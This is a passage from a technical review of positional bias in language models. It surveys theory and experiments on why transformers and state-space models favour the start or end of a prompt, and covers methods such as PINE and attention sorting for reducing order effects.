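Chowdhury describes the middle of the prompt as a "factorial dead zone" because of the (r−1)! in the denominator. The description fits a network without residual connections much better than one with them. If all 24 layers of a network use attention alone, the influence halfway through the prompt is about 8 × 10⁻²⁷, compared with 1 for an even spread. With residual connections and α = 0.1, it is 0.46, so the middle is still at a disadvantage but keeps substantial influence. Chowdhury acknowledges that routes mixing attention with skips raise the minimum influence.

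Under the formula, influence also falls from the first token to the second-last and then jumps at the last, so the second-last token (token 3 in the four-token example) has the least influence. The right arm of this U is therefore only one token wide. In *Lost in the Middle*, however, the passages that benefited from being last were whole paragraphs, and the question came after them. An untrained network would give such a passage some of the lowest influence in the prompt. The formula therefore explains the primacy in those results much better than the recency.

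### From collapse to a U

Wu and colleagues proved the primacy part in 2025 for networks made only of attention layers with a causal mask. Their theorem holds for any input and for any weights that stay within fixed bounds, including trained ones.

The proof depends on the fact that softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, never produces an exact zero. There is therefore some smallest weight, ε, that every token puts on token 1 in every layer. Token 1 can draw only on itself, so it never loses any of its share. The combined share of all the other tokens must then shrink by a factor of at least 1−ε per layer. For token j, the bound after t further layers is

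influence of token j ≤ C · (1 − (j−1)ε)^t

where C is a constant below 1. As the network gets deeper, every influence except token 1's goes to zero.

Changing the mask does not remove the effect. If each token can see only a window of recent tokens, Wu and colleagues find that influence still converges on the first token in the prompt, but more slowly. If all tokens can see a shared prefix of K tokens, influence converges on that prefix, and each token in the prefix keeps some influence.

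A limit of this kind gives little information about how quickly the bias grows with depth. Trained attention can be very selective, which makes ε tiny. If ε were one millionth, the bound would let token 2 keep 99.99% of its starting influence after 100 layers. The theorem therefore proves the direction of the bias, but it doesn't imply that a trained model of ordinary depth must show a large primacy bias.

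Deep language models do not collapse onto their first token. Wu and colleagues left residual connections to future work, although their small trained networks suggested that these connections complicate the effect of depth. Two papers from early 2026, one by Chowdhury and one by Herasimchyk and colleagues, added residual connections to the theory. Herasimchyk and colleagues let the share taken from attention vary by layer, and proved that the outcome at infinite depth depends on the sum of those shares. Later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite, but the first token has all the influence if the sum is infinite, as in the attention-only theorem.

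A residual connection is not enough to prevent collapse, because any fixed α above zero adds up to infinity as layers are added without limit. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that Chowdhury's formula also leads to collapse if the prompt length stays fixed while layers are added. Extending the four-token example shows how much this matters at realistic depths.

| Layers | Share from attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
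|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 24 | 50% | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 24 | 10% | 0.543 | 0.192 | 0.111 | 0.154 |

When attention and the residual connection contribute equally to each layer's output, the U-shaped positional bias present after two layers has disappeared by layer 24. It is present at layer 24 if attention contributes only a tenth. The architecture includes both the causal mask and the residual connection, but the balance between their effects depends on the sizes of the weights, which training changes.

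Herasimchyk and colleagues prove three results for networks of ordinary depth. Adding a layer either moves influence towards the start of the prompt or leaves it where it is. Strengthening the residual connections moves influence towards the end, and so does a positional encoding that favours recent tokens. The proofs assume that a later token never puts more of its attention on any opening stretch of the prompt than an earlier token does. Real models come close to meeting this condition when their attention is averaged over many texts. In the models with rotary encoding, 0.42% of the comparisons between tokens broke it, by tiny amounts.

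### LayerNorm as another source of recency

In *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Findings of ACL 2026), Kim, Liu and colleagues trace recency bias to a different component, layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. According to a summary by Herasimchyk and colleagues, the result concerns a simplified model with very long vectors, in which LayerNorm makes the second layer's attention scores favour recent tokens. The effect also appears when the model has residual connections.

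To see how this might happen, suppose the four tokens start as orthogonal vectors of length 1, and the score for a pair of vectors is their dot product. After the first layer, the fourth vector is the average of all four tokens, the third is the average of the first three, and so on. The dot product of the fourth vector with each of the four is then 1/4. Later vectors have more tokens in common with the fourth, but averaging also makes them shorter, and the two effects cancel. Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes the shortening, and the scores become 0.50, 0.71, 0.87 and 1.00 from the first vector to the fourth.

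Kim and colleagues' result is compatible with the residual account because the two describe different quantities. Kim and colleagues study which tokens a single layer's scores favour, while Chowdhury's formula and the theorems on collapse concern tokens' total influence on the output after all layers. A single layer can favour recent tokens even when the whole stack favours early ones, because early tokens have many more routes to the output.

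In the calculation above, similar vectors get high scores. But an untrained network passes the two vectors being compared through separate random weights, so similarity does not raise the score on average and the slope disappears. This kind of recency bias would need weights that make similar vectors attend to each other, which training could produce. The bias would be spread gradually over many tokens, so it could help explain why a whole passage near the end does well when the residual spike covers only one token. Nobody has yet measured how much of the recency bias in a large model comes from each source.

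Herasimchyk and colleagues leave normalisation out of their theory, and it still predicts the influence curves of trained models quite well. For models with rotary encoding, this is weak evidence against a role for LayerNorm, because the prediction uses attention weights taken from the trained model, which would already include LayerNorm's effect. The evidence is better for models with ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts a fixed penalty from each attention score for every token of distance, because the predictions were still close when the researchers set the content part of the scores to zero.

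### Why rotary encoding starts to matter only with training

In an untrained network, both vectors in a comparison are equally likely to point in any direction. Rotary encoding rotates these vectors, which leaves them just as random. The score therefore has the same distribution at every distance, and the average weights remain 1/i. Chowdhury calls this an exact consequence of symmetry. The argument does not cover GPT-2, which adds a position signal to each token's vector instead of rotating it.

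Training removes the symmetry by giving the vectors preferred directions. If two vectors point almost the same way, turning them apart lowers their score, and the greater the distance between the tokens, the greater the turn. Wu and colleagues assume just this kind of alignment, and consider only the slowest of RoPE's rotations, about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Within one layer, the weight on a token d positions back then falls roughly as

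exp(−c · d² · θ²)

where θ is the angle per token and c is a constant. With c = 1, the factor is 0.99 at a distance of 1,000 tokens and 0.37 at 10,000. So RoPE can have no effect on the untrained curve and still produce recency in a trained model.

Stacking layers works against this decay, because distant tokens have more routes to the output. The balance is easiest to see with an explicit distance penalty of m per token. In the attention-only theory of Wu and colleagues, the most influential token is then about

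(H−1) / (e^m − 1)

positions back. With m = 0.223, the value in their experiments, every extra layer moves the peak back by four tokens. A two-layer network would favour a token four positions from the end, and a 24-layer network one 92 positions from the end. In a long prompt that is a single hump, not a U. Chowdhury goes too far in saying that efforts to flatten positional encodings misunderstand the geometry of the network. The symmetry argument shows that RoPE does not cause the bias at birth, but it doesn't show that RoPE contributes nothing later.

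### Measurements before and after training

Chowdhury tested the formula against the influence curve of the untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, which records how much the output changes when the vector at each position changes slightly. The rank correlation between the two curves was 0.99, but rank correlation measures only whether they put the positions in the same order. The formula predicts a steady fall everywhere except at the last token, so any steadily falling curve would score almost as well, however large or small the drop. The Wasserstein distance, which was 0.02, is more informative because it measures how far influence would have to move along the prompt to turn one curve into the other.

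Untrained GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) had the same U-shape. Both use a different positional encoding and type of normalisation from Qwen2, so the shape is not specific to one design. The measured networks also included the normalisation and per-token processing that the formula omits.

Chowdhury then compared the untrained Qwen2-0.5B with the pretrained version on 200 sequences from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries paired with Wikipedia pages. Both versions had the U-shaped curve. The ratio of the highest influence to the lowest was about 100 before pretraining and about 1,000 after it, so training made the curve steeper on this measure. The ratio doesn't show whether the peak rose or the trough sank.

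Pretraining also spread the spike at the last token backwards over the final 10–15% of the prompt, or roughly 200 to 300 tokens. In Qwen2-0.5B, at least, the architecture produces the primacy bias and a one-token spike, but the broader recency bias appears only with training.

The pretrained model also had sharp local peaks. To find out what caused them, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents with no marker between them. Peaks appeared at the joins in the pretrained model but not in the untrained one. The pretrained model had learned to react to a change of subject wherever it occurred. This shows that pretraining can give particular positions in the middle much more influence, depending on their content.

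Chowdhury trained a new Qwen2-0.5B for 100 steps and measured its influence curve after each one. The local peaks emerged within about 50 steps, while the middle became weaker relative to the last token. But each step used a single window of 2,048 tokens, so the run covered only about 200,000 tokens from 50 documents. That is too little training to show whether a longer run would have raised the middle.

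All of these before-and-after comparisons use small models, the largest with 494 million parameters. Herasimchyk and colleagues studied ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, but not their untrained versions. They measured the share that each layer takes from attention, used it to predict the influence curve, and compared the prediction with measured influence on three collections of text. The average mismatch was 9% of the prompt's length. It was 60% when they assumed equal mixing in every layer and 62% when they assumed no residual connections, because both assumptions put nearly all the influence on the first token, while the measured curves were broad and often U-shaped.

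Chowdhury objects that a prediction built from measurements of trained models can't show what the architecture does by itself. The objection is fair, particularly for the models with rotary encoding, where the mixing shares, attention weights and later projections in the prediction all come from training. For the ALiBi models, only the mixing shares do. The comparison does establish that the same few forces still describe influence in large models after pretraining.

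Herasimchyk and colleagues tested this theory in six of the models by multiplying the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 while leaving the residual connections unchanged. The theory predicts that weaker attention will shift influence from the first tokens to the last, and that stronger attention will do the reverse. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted. In Qwen3-8B, weaker attention raised the last 26 tokens' share of influence by 2.3 percentage points, compared with a predicted 7.0. The researchers suggest that the later layers partly compensate for the change in attention strength.

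### From influence to accuracy

These measurements don't include accuracy, and a model could ignore the middle of most prompts and still find an answer there. Herasimchyk and colleagues say that connecting their curves to retrieval failures remains future work. Li and colleagues found a position gap of 1.5 points in DeepSeek-V4 on English exam questions, which shows that the quality of answers can be nearly independent of position in a model of this general type.

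The last few words of an ordinary text are the best guide to the next one, so a trained model that predicts well should rely on them more. Some of the recency in the measured influence curves is therefore a correct use of content rather than bias.

Chowdhury's measure has another weakness in pretrained models. To save computation, it tracks the sum of the scores that the network assigns to all possible next tokens, but adding the same amount to every score changes this sum without changing the predicted probabilities. This hardly matters in an untrained network, because the theory gives every combination of scores the same positional curve, but that isn't guaranteed after training. Herasimchyk and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking the probability of the model's top prediction. They also repeated the test by blanking out one token at a time and got similar curves.

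The least secure step is the inference that the middle of a prompt will stay at a disadvantage because it starts with one. This rests on Chowdhury's argument that the middle provides little signal during training. But a transformer uses the same learned attention weights at every position, so what it learns from evidence near the start or end of a prompt can also help it use evidence in the middle.

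The theorems allow a trained network to favour the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token case that meets the conditions of their finite-depth results. The second token puts 99% of its attention on itself, and the third puts 98% on the second. When the attention shares of many thin layers add up to 2, the influences of the three tokens are 0.020, 0.842 and 0.138, an inverted U. There is still a pull towards the first token, because the second and third tokens each put 1% of their attention on it, but the shares would have to add up to about 69 before the first token held half of the influence.

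## Models trained from scratch on controlled data

The three-token example shows that a network with a causal mask can favour the middle of its input. The positions a real model favours depend partly on its training data. For a released language model, nobody knows how often useful information appeared at the start, middle or end of its training texts.

Training a model from scratch removes this uncertainty because the experimenter chooses the architecture and generates the data, and so can change one while holding the other fixed. However, the tasks are small and artificial.

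### Recalling a whole list or only its end

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from random weights on two tasks from research on human memory. They used 100,000 lists of 64 nouns and trained for 25 epochs.

In the free recall task, the model had to output all 64 nouns in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the running span task, a marker at the end of the list specified a number n, drawn at random from 1 to 7, and the model had to output only the last n nouns. It therefore always needed the last noun, needed the second-last in six of seven trials and the seventh from the end in one of seven, and never needed the first 57.

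Training on running span produced recency, which the training data rewarded. Training on free recall produced a weak kind of primacy that appeared in the order of the models' answers. All three models recalled nearly every noun, so their accuracy hardly varied with position, and they tended to start at the beginning of the list and move forward. The researchers had shuffled the target answers, so the training data gave no reason to prefer this order. But if a model always writes its most probable noun, even a tiny preference for the first one will make it start there every time.

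A third version of the task asked for both answers, first the last n nouns and then the whole list. The GPT-2 models' accuracy on the whole list now formed a U-shaped curve. The data can explain the higher accuracy at the end of the list, because each trial required the last noun twice and the first 57 only once, but not the higher accuracy at the start, because the first noun was needed no more often than those in the middle. The order of the two answers may have exaggerated the recency effect, since a model had just written the last few nouns when it started on the whole list and could copy them from its own answer.

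Llama-3.2 1B stayed almost perfect on the combined task, though it now began its recall from either end of the list. Salvatore and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models have less position bias. But besides being larger than GPT-2, Llama also uses rotary encoding, which GPT-2 doesn't.

Another task was closer to ordinary next-token prediction. The model read a list of 64 symbols, then a cue (a short run copied from the list) and some blanks, which it had to fill with the symbols that came next in the list. When the cues were drawn evenly from the whole list, or mostly from its end, the models did about as well as the task allowed. When each trial included one cue of each kind, the U-shaped curve returned, strongly in both GPT-2 models and slightly in Llama.

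### Reading in one direction

To find out what causes the left arm, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other architectures on free recall. One was a recurrent network, which reads a list item by item and updates an internal memory. It recalled the beginning of the list almost perfectly and usually started its answer with the first item. The other was T5, a transformer with an encoder that reads the list and a decoder that writes the answer. The encoder has no causal mask, so every item can draw on every other. T5's recall curve was flat, and it was about equally likely to start from anywhere in the list.

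T5 writes its answer one token at a time, as GPT-2 does, so the relevant difference is more likely to be how a model reads the list than how it writes the answer. Flan-UL2, whose encoder also has no causal mask, fits this explanation because it shows a small gap on inputs no longer than those in its training. But T5 and the recurrent network also differ in nearly every other respect, so comparing them can't show that the direction of reading alone causes the effect.

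An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of a transformer's attention regardless of its content. Wu and colleagues found sinks on the first token even in tiny networks trained on data without any positional skew. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention layers in which the first token received more than 80% of a head's attention on average. In free recall, accuracy then fell across the whole list, but most for the first noun. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape. Performance on running span did not change significantly.

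Disrupting attention at any position other than the first in GPT-2 Small hurt recall only around that position. The first token therefore seems to help the model retrieve items from the whole list, not just from its beginning. The intervention is imprecise, though, because it also removes everything else the disrupted layer was doing. Performance on the running span task may have survived simply because recalling at most seven recent nouns is easier.

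### Changing one thing at a time

Wu and colleagues varied the mask, the encoding and the data separately, in networks made of attention layers followed by a small classifier. Each input contained eight items, each followed by its label, and ended with a query item. The network had to give the label of an item from the same class as the query. At test time the classes were new and had randomly assigned labels, so the network could find the answer only in the input. The researchers measured bias with pairs of test sets that differed in which of two positions held the correct item.

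In models trained on data with answers spread evenly across positions, the bias towards the start grew with model depth under every positional encoding. The difference between the middle and the last position was much smaller, and no U-shaped pattern appeared across positions. Rotary encoding weakened the bias towards the start, and an explicit distance penalty weakened it more, as the proofs predict.

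They then trained two-layer networks on skewed data. The table shows which position networks with a causal mask learned to favour with no positional encoding, with rotary encoding, and with an older encoding that adds a position signal to each token's vector.

| Position of the answer in training | No encoding | With an encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | Start | Start |
| Always in the middle | Start | Middle |
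| Always last | Start | End |
| First or last, equally often | Start | Both ends |

Wu and colleagues argue against an earlier suggestion that the causal mask can replace a positional encoding. If it could, the networks trained without an encoding should have learned the other skews too. This evidence is limited because the networks had only two layers, and deeper ones might learn those skews.

The U-shaped pattern appeared only when the answers in the training data were at both ends. In this experiment, networks with a positional encoding learned to favour both ends even without a causal mask.

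In Salvatore and colleagues' combined task, by contrast, the data favoured only the end, yet the U-shaped curve still appeared. The two results are compatible because the combined task also required the whole list, and needing all positions equally produces primacy in a model that reads in one direction. In both studies, a transformer favoured the end only when the training data did. This also agrees with Chowdhury's measurements, in which the untrained network favoured only the last token and broader recency developed during training.

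### Models without attention

State-space models have no attention and no mask. They read one token at a time and store what they have read in a state of fixed size, which they update as follows:

h_t = A_t · h_(t−1) + B_t · x_t

Here x_t is the new token, h_t is the state after processing it, B_t controls how much of the token enters the state, and A_t controls how much of the old state is kept. The entries of A_t usually lie between 0 and 1. Mamba, a widely used family of these models, computes A_t and B_t from the current token, so the old state can decay faster at some points in a text than at others.

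Old content is multiplied by A at every step. If A is always 0.9, a token 100 steps back keeps about 0.003% of its original strength, compared with 37% if A is always 0.99.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that influence within a state space layer falls off at least exponentially with distance. They found this decay in Mamba models of several sizes, both at random initialisation and throughout training. The architecture of these models therefore tends to favour recent tokens. In a test with one false statement hidden in a long document, Mamba-Codestral-7B retrieved the statement more reliably when it was near the end, while the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a transformer, did not depend on the statement's position.

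Wang and colleagues also changed the architecture to counter the decay. They fixed one entry of A_t at 1, so that part of the state never fades, and another at 0, so that part of it holds only the current token. The 0 entry is meant to keep token representations from becoming too alike as layers are added. They trained four-layer Mamba models to look up values in lists of 64 to 256 key-value pairs. Average accuracy rose from 71.6% to 93.4%, and accuracy on the longest lists from 33.5% to 81.6%. They report the results by list length rather than by position, so the experiment shows better long-range memory but not necessarily a flatter curve across positions.

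*Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (Morita, 2025) reports primacy and no recency in S4, an older state-space model, trained from scratch. A model whose memory fades with distance should show the reverse. S4 read a list of 64, 128 or 256 different integers, then a series of test integers, and had to decide whether each had been in the list. Every list position was equally likely to come up at every point in the test. S4 was most accurate on the first integers in the list, and least accurate on the last ones when they came up at the start of the test. The model had never seen human writing, so it can't have learned primacy from the way people arrange text.

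The primacy effect remained when Morita froze the matrices that correspond to A and B at their starting values. The step size, which sets how much the state changes with each token, was then the only trainable quantity that affected the memory's dynamics. Training concentrated the step sizes below about 0.03, and longer lists led to smaller steps. Small steps preserve old content but make neighbouring items harder to tell apart. This explains how the first integers survive but not why the model remembers them better than the last ones, which Morita leaves open.

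Reading in one direction does not guarantee primacy, either. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, was equally accurate at all list positions in the same test, whereas the recurrent network of Salvatore and colleagues showed strong primacy. The difference may come from the tasks, since recognising an item differs from producing the whole list. Morita could not compare S4 with a transformer or Mamba, because both solved the task perfectly.

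Mamba does show both primacy and recency effects on a harder task. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave two released models, Mamba 1.4B and Falcon Mamba 7B, lists of 8 to 128 facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked for one of them. Recall was U-shaped, with facts at the start and end of the list recalled better than those in the middle. Recall of the middle facts was worse when every fact used the same verb than when the verbs varied.

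To explain the primacy effect, they searched for channels (the separate dimensions that a layer processes in parallel) whose state hardly decays. A channel qualified if more than 70% of its state entries kept at least 70% of their strength from the first token to the end of the list. For a list of 32 facts, about 128 tokens, that requires an average A of about 0.997. Such channels were rare and clustered in a few layers of Falcon Mamba, especially layer 17. Blocking them from carrying the first fact forward sharply reduced recall of that fact, while doing the same to randomly chosen channels had little effect.

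The recency effect was easier to disrupt. Random tokens inserted between the list and the question lowered recall throughout the list, especially for the latest facts. Mamba's state normally starts as all zeros. When Airlangga and colleagues filled the starting state of layer 31 with random numbers between 0 and 1 instead, recall improved mainly in the middle of the list, which flattened the curve. Starting from zeros may therefore favour whatever enters the state first. This could also be relevant to Morita's puzzle, though nobody seems to have tried the same change in S4.

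Airlangga and colleagues' models learned from ordinary text, so their experiments show where the biases are but not whether the text caused them. The evidence on what causes the biases comes from Morita for primacy and from Wang and colleagues for recency, and neither effect requires an attention mechanism.

### Comparing released models

Two studies compare transformers directly with state-space models, but they use released models, so the researchers did not control where useful information appeared in the training data.

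*Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) used the ten-document version of the *Lost in the Middle* test with 800 questions. It measured primacy and recency as accuracy at the start and end, respectively, minus accuracy in the middle. Primacy was 5.2 percentage points for Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, compared with −0.1 for Mamba-2.8B and −1.8 for Mamba-2 2.7B. Recency was similar in all three, at 7.5, 7.7 and 10.5 points. The models were trained on the same text, so data is unlikely to explain the difference in primacy, but they differ in depth, positional encoding and use of attention.

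The result was less certain in a more closely matched comparison of two 8-billion-parameter models. They share training data, depth and positional setup, but one is pure Mamba-2 and the other has a few attention layers. Primacy was 0.8 points in the pure model and 2.7 in the mixed one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 4.4 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

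Mamba's lack of primacy also depended on the prompt. When Behera and colleagues put the question both before and after the documents, Mamba's primacy rose from zero to 10.3 points. A different prompt template cut the transformer's primacy from 7.0 to 0.5 points. These changes are at least as large as the difference between the two architectures. Changing the training text had much less effect. Two Mamba models with the same architecture, trained on different collections, differed in overall accuracy but not detectably in the shape of their curves. But both collections are large bodies of ordinary text and may place useful information in similar positions. Behera and colleagues call their results exploratory and have set aside 1,855 questions for later confirmation.

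In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) found no pattern that separated transformers from attention-free models. They built prompts from random tokens, repeated one token several times, and measured the probability each of seven models assigned to the tokens that had followed it earlier. Averaging over 5,000 prompts removed any effect of the tokens' meaning. Mistral showed a recency bias and Falcon Mamba showed a primacy bias. Gemma, another transformer, favoured the middle when the repeated token occurred only a few times and the end when it occurred more often. RecurrentGemma had a U-shaped curve, but it combines recurrence with some local attention, so its result is not evidence about attention-free models.

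When Bajaj and colleagues switched off the 5% of channels in Falcon Mamba that contributed most to this kind of recall, it fell by 93%, compared with 11% for randomly chosen channels. When they switched off only 1%, the random channels had the larger effect, so this recall depends on more than a handful of channels.

Falcon Mamba showed primacy with short facts and with random tokens, but the Mamba models in Behera and colleagues' study showed none with whole documents. A released model's position bias can vary with the task, which limits what any comparison of model families can establish.

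### From short lists to large models

In the from-scratch experiments, training data and model design affect positional bias differently in transformers and state-space models. In transformers, the data determine whether the advantage at the end of the input extends beyond the last token. The one-directional design adds a bias towards the start, which remains even when the training task draws equally on all positions. In state-space models, the design favours recent tokens, and primacy depends on parts of the memory that fade slowly.

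Applying this to large language models requires an untested assumption. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that pretraining, like their combined task, sometimes requires a model to use information from anywhere in the text and sometimes what came just before. This is plausible, since the next word often depends on the last few, but they did not measure these demands in real text. Wu and colleagues likewise leave open whether natural language places important information at both ends, as their skewed data did.

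Diffusion language models allow a larger test of the one-directional explanation. They learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so they don't need a causal mask. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, on questions whose rule it had to infer from examples. They placed a block of 10 relevant examples among 40 irrelevant ones. Accuracy was highest when the relevant block came just before the question and fell steadily as the block moved away, without strong primacy. When the researchers moved the question, the best position for the examples moved with it, so the apparent recency was a preference for text near the question.

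This matches the T5 result at a much larger scale, since in both cases a model without a causal mask lacked strong primacy. But when Piskorz and colleagues measured each example's influence on the answer instead of accuracy, they found a U-shape in LLaDA too, though it was flatter than in ordinary language models. Retrievers without a causal mask can also have strong primacy, as Yu and colleagues point out, so the mask is one of several sources of primacy.

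Small experiments seem to predict the direction of a bias in large models better than its size. Small networks reading eight labelled items and Pythia reading ten documents both show a bias towards the start of the input. The size of this bias varied with depth and encoding in the small networks and with the prompt in the released models, so its size on a toy task can't predict its size in a large model.

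Piskorz and colleagues also tested Dream-7B, which began as Qwen2.5, an ordinary causal transformer, and was then trained further as a diffusion model that can use text on both sides of a blank. Dream-7B still generally did better when the relevant examples were to the left of the question, the only side that Qwen2.5 could have used.

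## Experiments inside trained models and across training stages

Dream-7B still tended to favour text on its left even without a causal mask. In the opposite experiment, researchers keep a trained model's weights and change the mask or the attention while the model runs. If the order effect disappears, it depended on what they changed.

### Making input order irrelevant

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PINE, a method that makes a model's output independent of the order of its documents without training. These documents can be search results, the two answers a judge compares, or the conditions in a maths problem. The user must specify which parts of the prompt are interchangeable.

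Only two operations in a transformer depend on token order, the causal mask and the positional encoding, and PINE changes both. If a prompt contains a question followed by documents D1, D2 and D3, PINE lets the tokens in each document attend to the other two documents, even those that come later. It keeps the causal mask within each document, because word order matters there.

The documents still need positions, and PINE assigns these by relevance. It first computes the attention between each pair of documents with the positional encoding left out:

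importance(D1, D2) = Σ_i Σ_j softmax(q_i · k_j / √d) / |D2|

Here i runs over the tokens of D1 and j over those of D2, q_i and k_j are the vectors being compared, each with d entries, and |D2| is the number of tokens in D2. In early trials without the division by |D2|, the position bias turned into a bias towards long documents.

When the tokens of D1 attend to the other documents, PINE gives D1 the last position, because in training tokens attended only to earlier text. It places the document most important to D1 next to it. If D2 is more important to D1 than D3 is, the order becomes D3, D2, D1. The order may be different for D2, and the tokens that follow the documents get their own ranking. PINE changes only the position numbers that enter the encoding, not the order of the text, so a document can have several positions at once.

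The proof that document order cannot matter under PINE goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is. If the vectors entering a layer don't depend on document order, neither do the importance scores, the new positions or the vectors leaving the layer. The proof requires PINE to be used in every layer and every attention operation.

The researchers tested PINE on RewardBench, where a judge must pick the better of two answers. The table gives accuracy on the reasoning questions. The "midpoint" column is the average accuracy across the two fixed orders.

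| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Midpoint | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE gains 8 to 10 points over the random order in most cases. But a random order should score close to the midpoint between the two fixed orders, and for three of these judges it scored below both, which is hard to explain. Measured against the midpoint, PINE gained 3.5 points with Llama-3-70B and almost nothing with Llama-3-8B, and it lost nearly 7 with Qwen1.5-72B. PINE certainly removes the order effect, but it is much less certain that it makes judges more accurate on average.

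On questions with search results, PINE scored 1.2 points above Llama-3-70B's ordinary average with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. It took about twice as long as normal inference for a pair of answers and about eight times as long for 20 documents, though the researchers had not optimised their code. Running a model on every possible order and averaging the results would also remove the bias, but 20 documents have more than 10¹⁸ orders. An earlier method, PCW, is also order-invariant because it blocks all attention between documents and gives them the same positions, but Llama-3-8B scored only 56.5% with it on the reasoning questions.

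PINE's success does not show whether the bias came from the training data or the architecture. A preference learned from data also needs the mask or the encoding to take effect, so PINE would remove the bias in either case.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the causal mask and rotary encoding. They blocked attention between documents but left the rotary positions unchanged, so document order could affect the answer only through the encoding. Llama-3 models then generally did better when the document with the answer was closer to the end. Restoring attention between documents helped most when that document was near the start. The causal mask therefore favours distant content, as the theory predicts, and rotary encoding favours nearby content. The encoding had no such effect in untrained networks, so its effect here depends on the trained weights. Blocking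 attention between documents also creates a condition that was absent from training, and this disruption may explain some of the difference between the results with and without blocking.

### Layer by layer

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how the weight on early and late positions changes with depth in four trained models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They moved a ten-word window through eight texts one word at a time, so every word appeared once in each position, which averaged out differences between words. For each layer, they calculated how much the next-word prediction depended on the vector at each position.

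If all positions had equal weight, the last two would account for 20% of the total. They accounted for 30–40% in the early layers, and their share rose with depth until the last word had nearly all of it in the final layer. The first two positions had more than 25% in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but less than 15% in most layers. The middle positions had even less weight in windows of 50 words. Function words such as "the" gained more weight from being near the end, while nouns and verbs kept more of their weight near the start.

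Some of this growing recency is unavoidable, because only the last token's vector can affect the output after the final layer. By then, that vector also contains information from earlier words. The method shows where information is at each layer rather than which words it came from, so its results don't contradict the strong primacy that Chowdhury found by tracing influence back to the input.

The curves were almost the same for every text, with correlations above 0.99, even after the researchers scrambled the words of one story. A later version of the paper says only that the curves reflect structure inside the model, which the results support. An early version calls the pattern "a fundamental architectural tendency", but Rahimi and colleagues did not test untrained copies, so the pattern could also come from training.

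### Correcting attention for position

If position distorts attention in a regular way, it should be possible to measure and subtract the distortion. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*. They applied it to Attention Sorting, a 2023 method that exploits a model's recency bias. The model generates the first token of an answer, and the software adds up the attention from that token to each document. The software then moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the prompt and starts again, five times in the standard version.

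Tang and colleagues suspected that the repeats were necessary only because position distorts the attention scores. They assumed that nearly all the documents in a long prompt are irrelevant, so the typical attention that documents get in each part of the prompt is an estimate of the bias there. They corrected the raw scores by subtracting this estimate or dividing by it. The prompts had about 166 documents and 28,000 tokens, with the answer in one document. The table gives the percentage of 600 questions that each model answered correctly.

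| Model | No sorting | One round | One corrected round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 72.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k | 35.8 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 |

The correction made no difference to the first model, because one ordinary round already moved the right document almost to the end. In the second model, which has a severe recency bias, the correction closed 37% of the gap between one round and five. That figure may be too high, because the settings were chosen on the same questions used to report the results.

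Tang and colleagues conclude that repeated sorting does something more than correct for position. Another possibility is that their correction was too simple. If a distant document gets so little attention that its relevance hardly registers, rescaling the score can't recover the difference, but moving the document closer and measuring again can. Both models are from the Llama 2 generation, so the result says little about current ones. (An automated research system designed and ran the study, with human review.)

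### Order bias before and after post-training

Researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, to find out how post-training affects a bias. Few such comparisons exist for order bias, and most take up a page or less in papers about other topics.

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Liu and colleagues suspected that instruction training might cause primacy, because its examples usually put the instruction first. They compared MPT-30B with its instruction-tuned version and found a U-shaped curve in both, with accuracy highest when the relevant information was at the start or end of the input. Tuning raised accuracy at every position and reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4. In the Llama-2 family, the shape of the curve depended on model size rather than tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model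 showed only a bias towards the end of the input, with or without post-training, and the U appeared only in the larger models. Post-training therefore did not create the U in these models, though it sometimes made it shallower.

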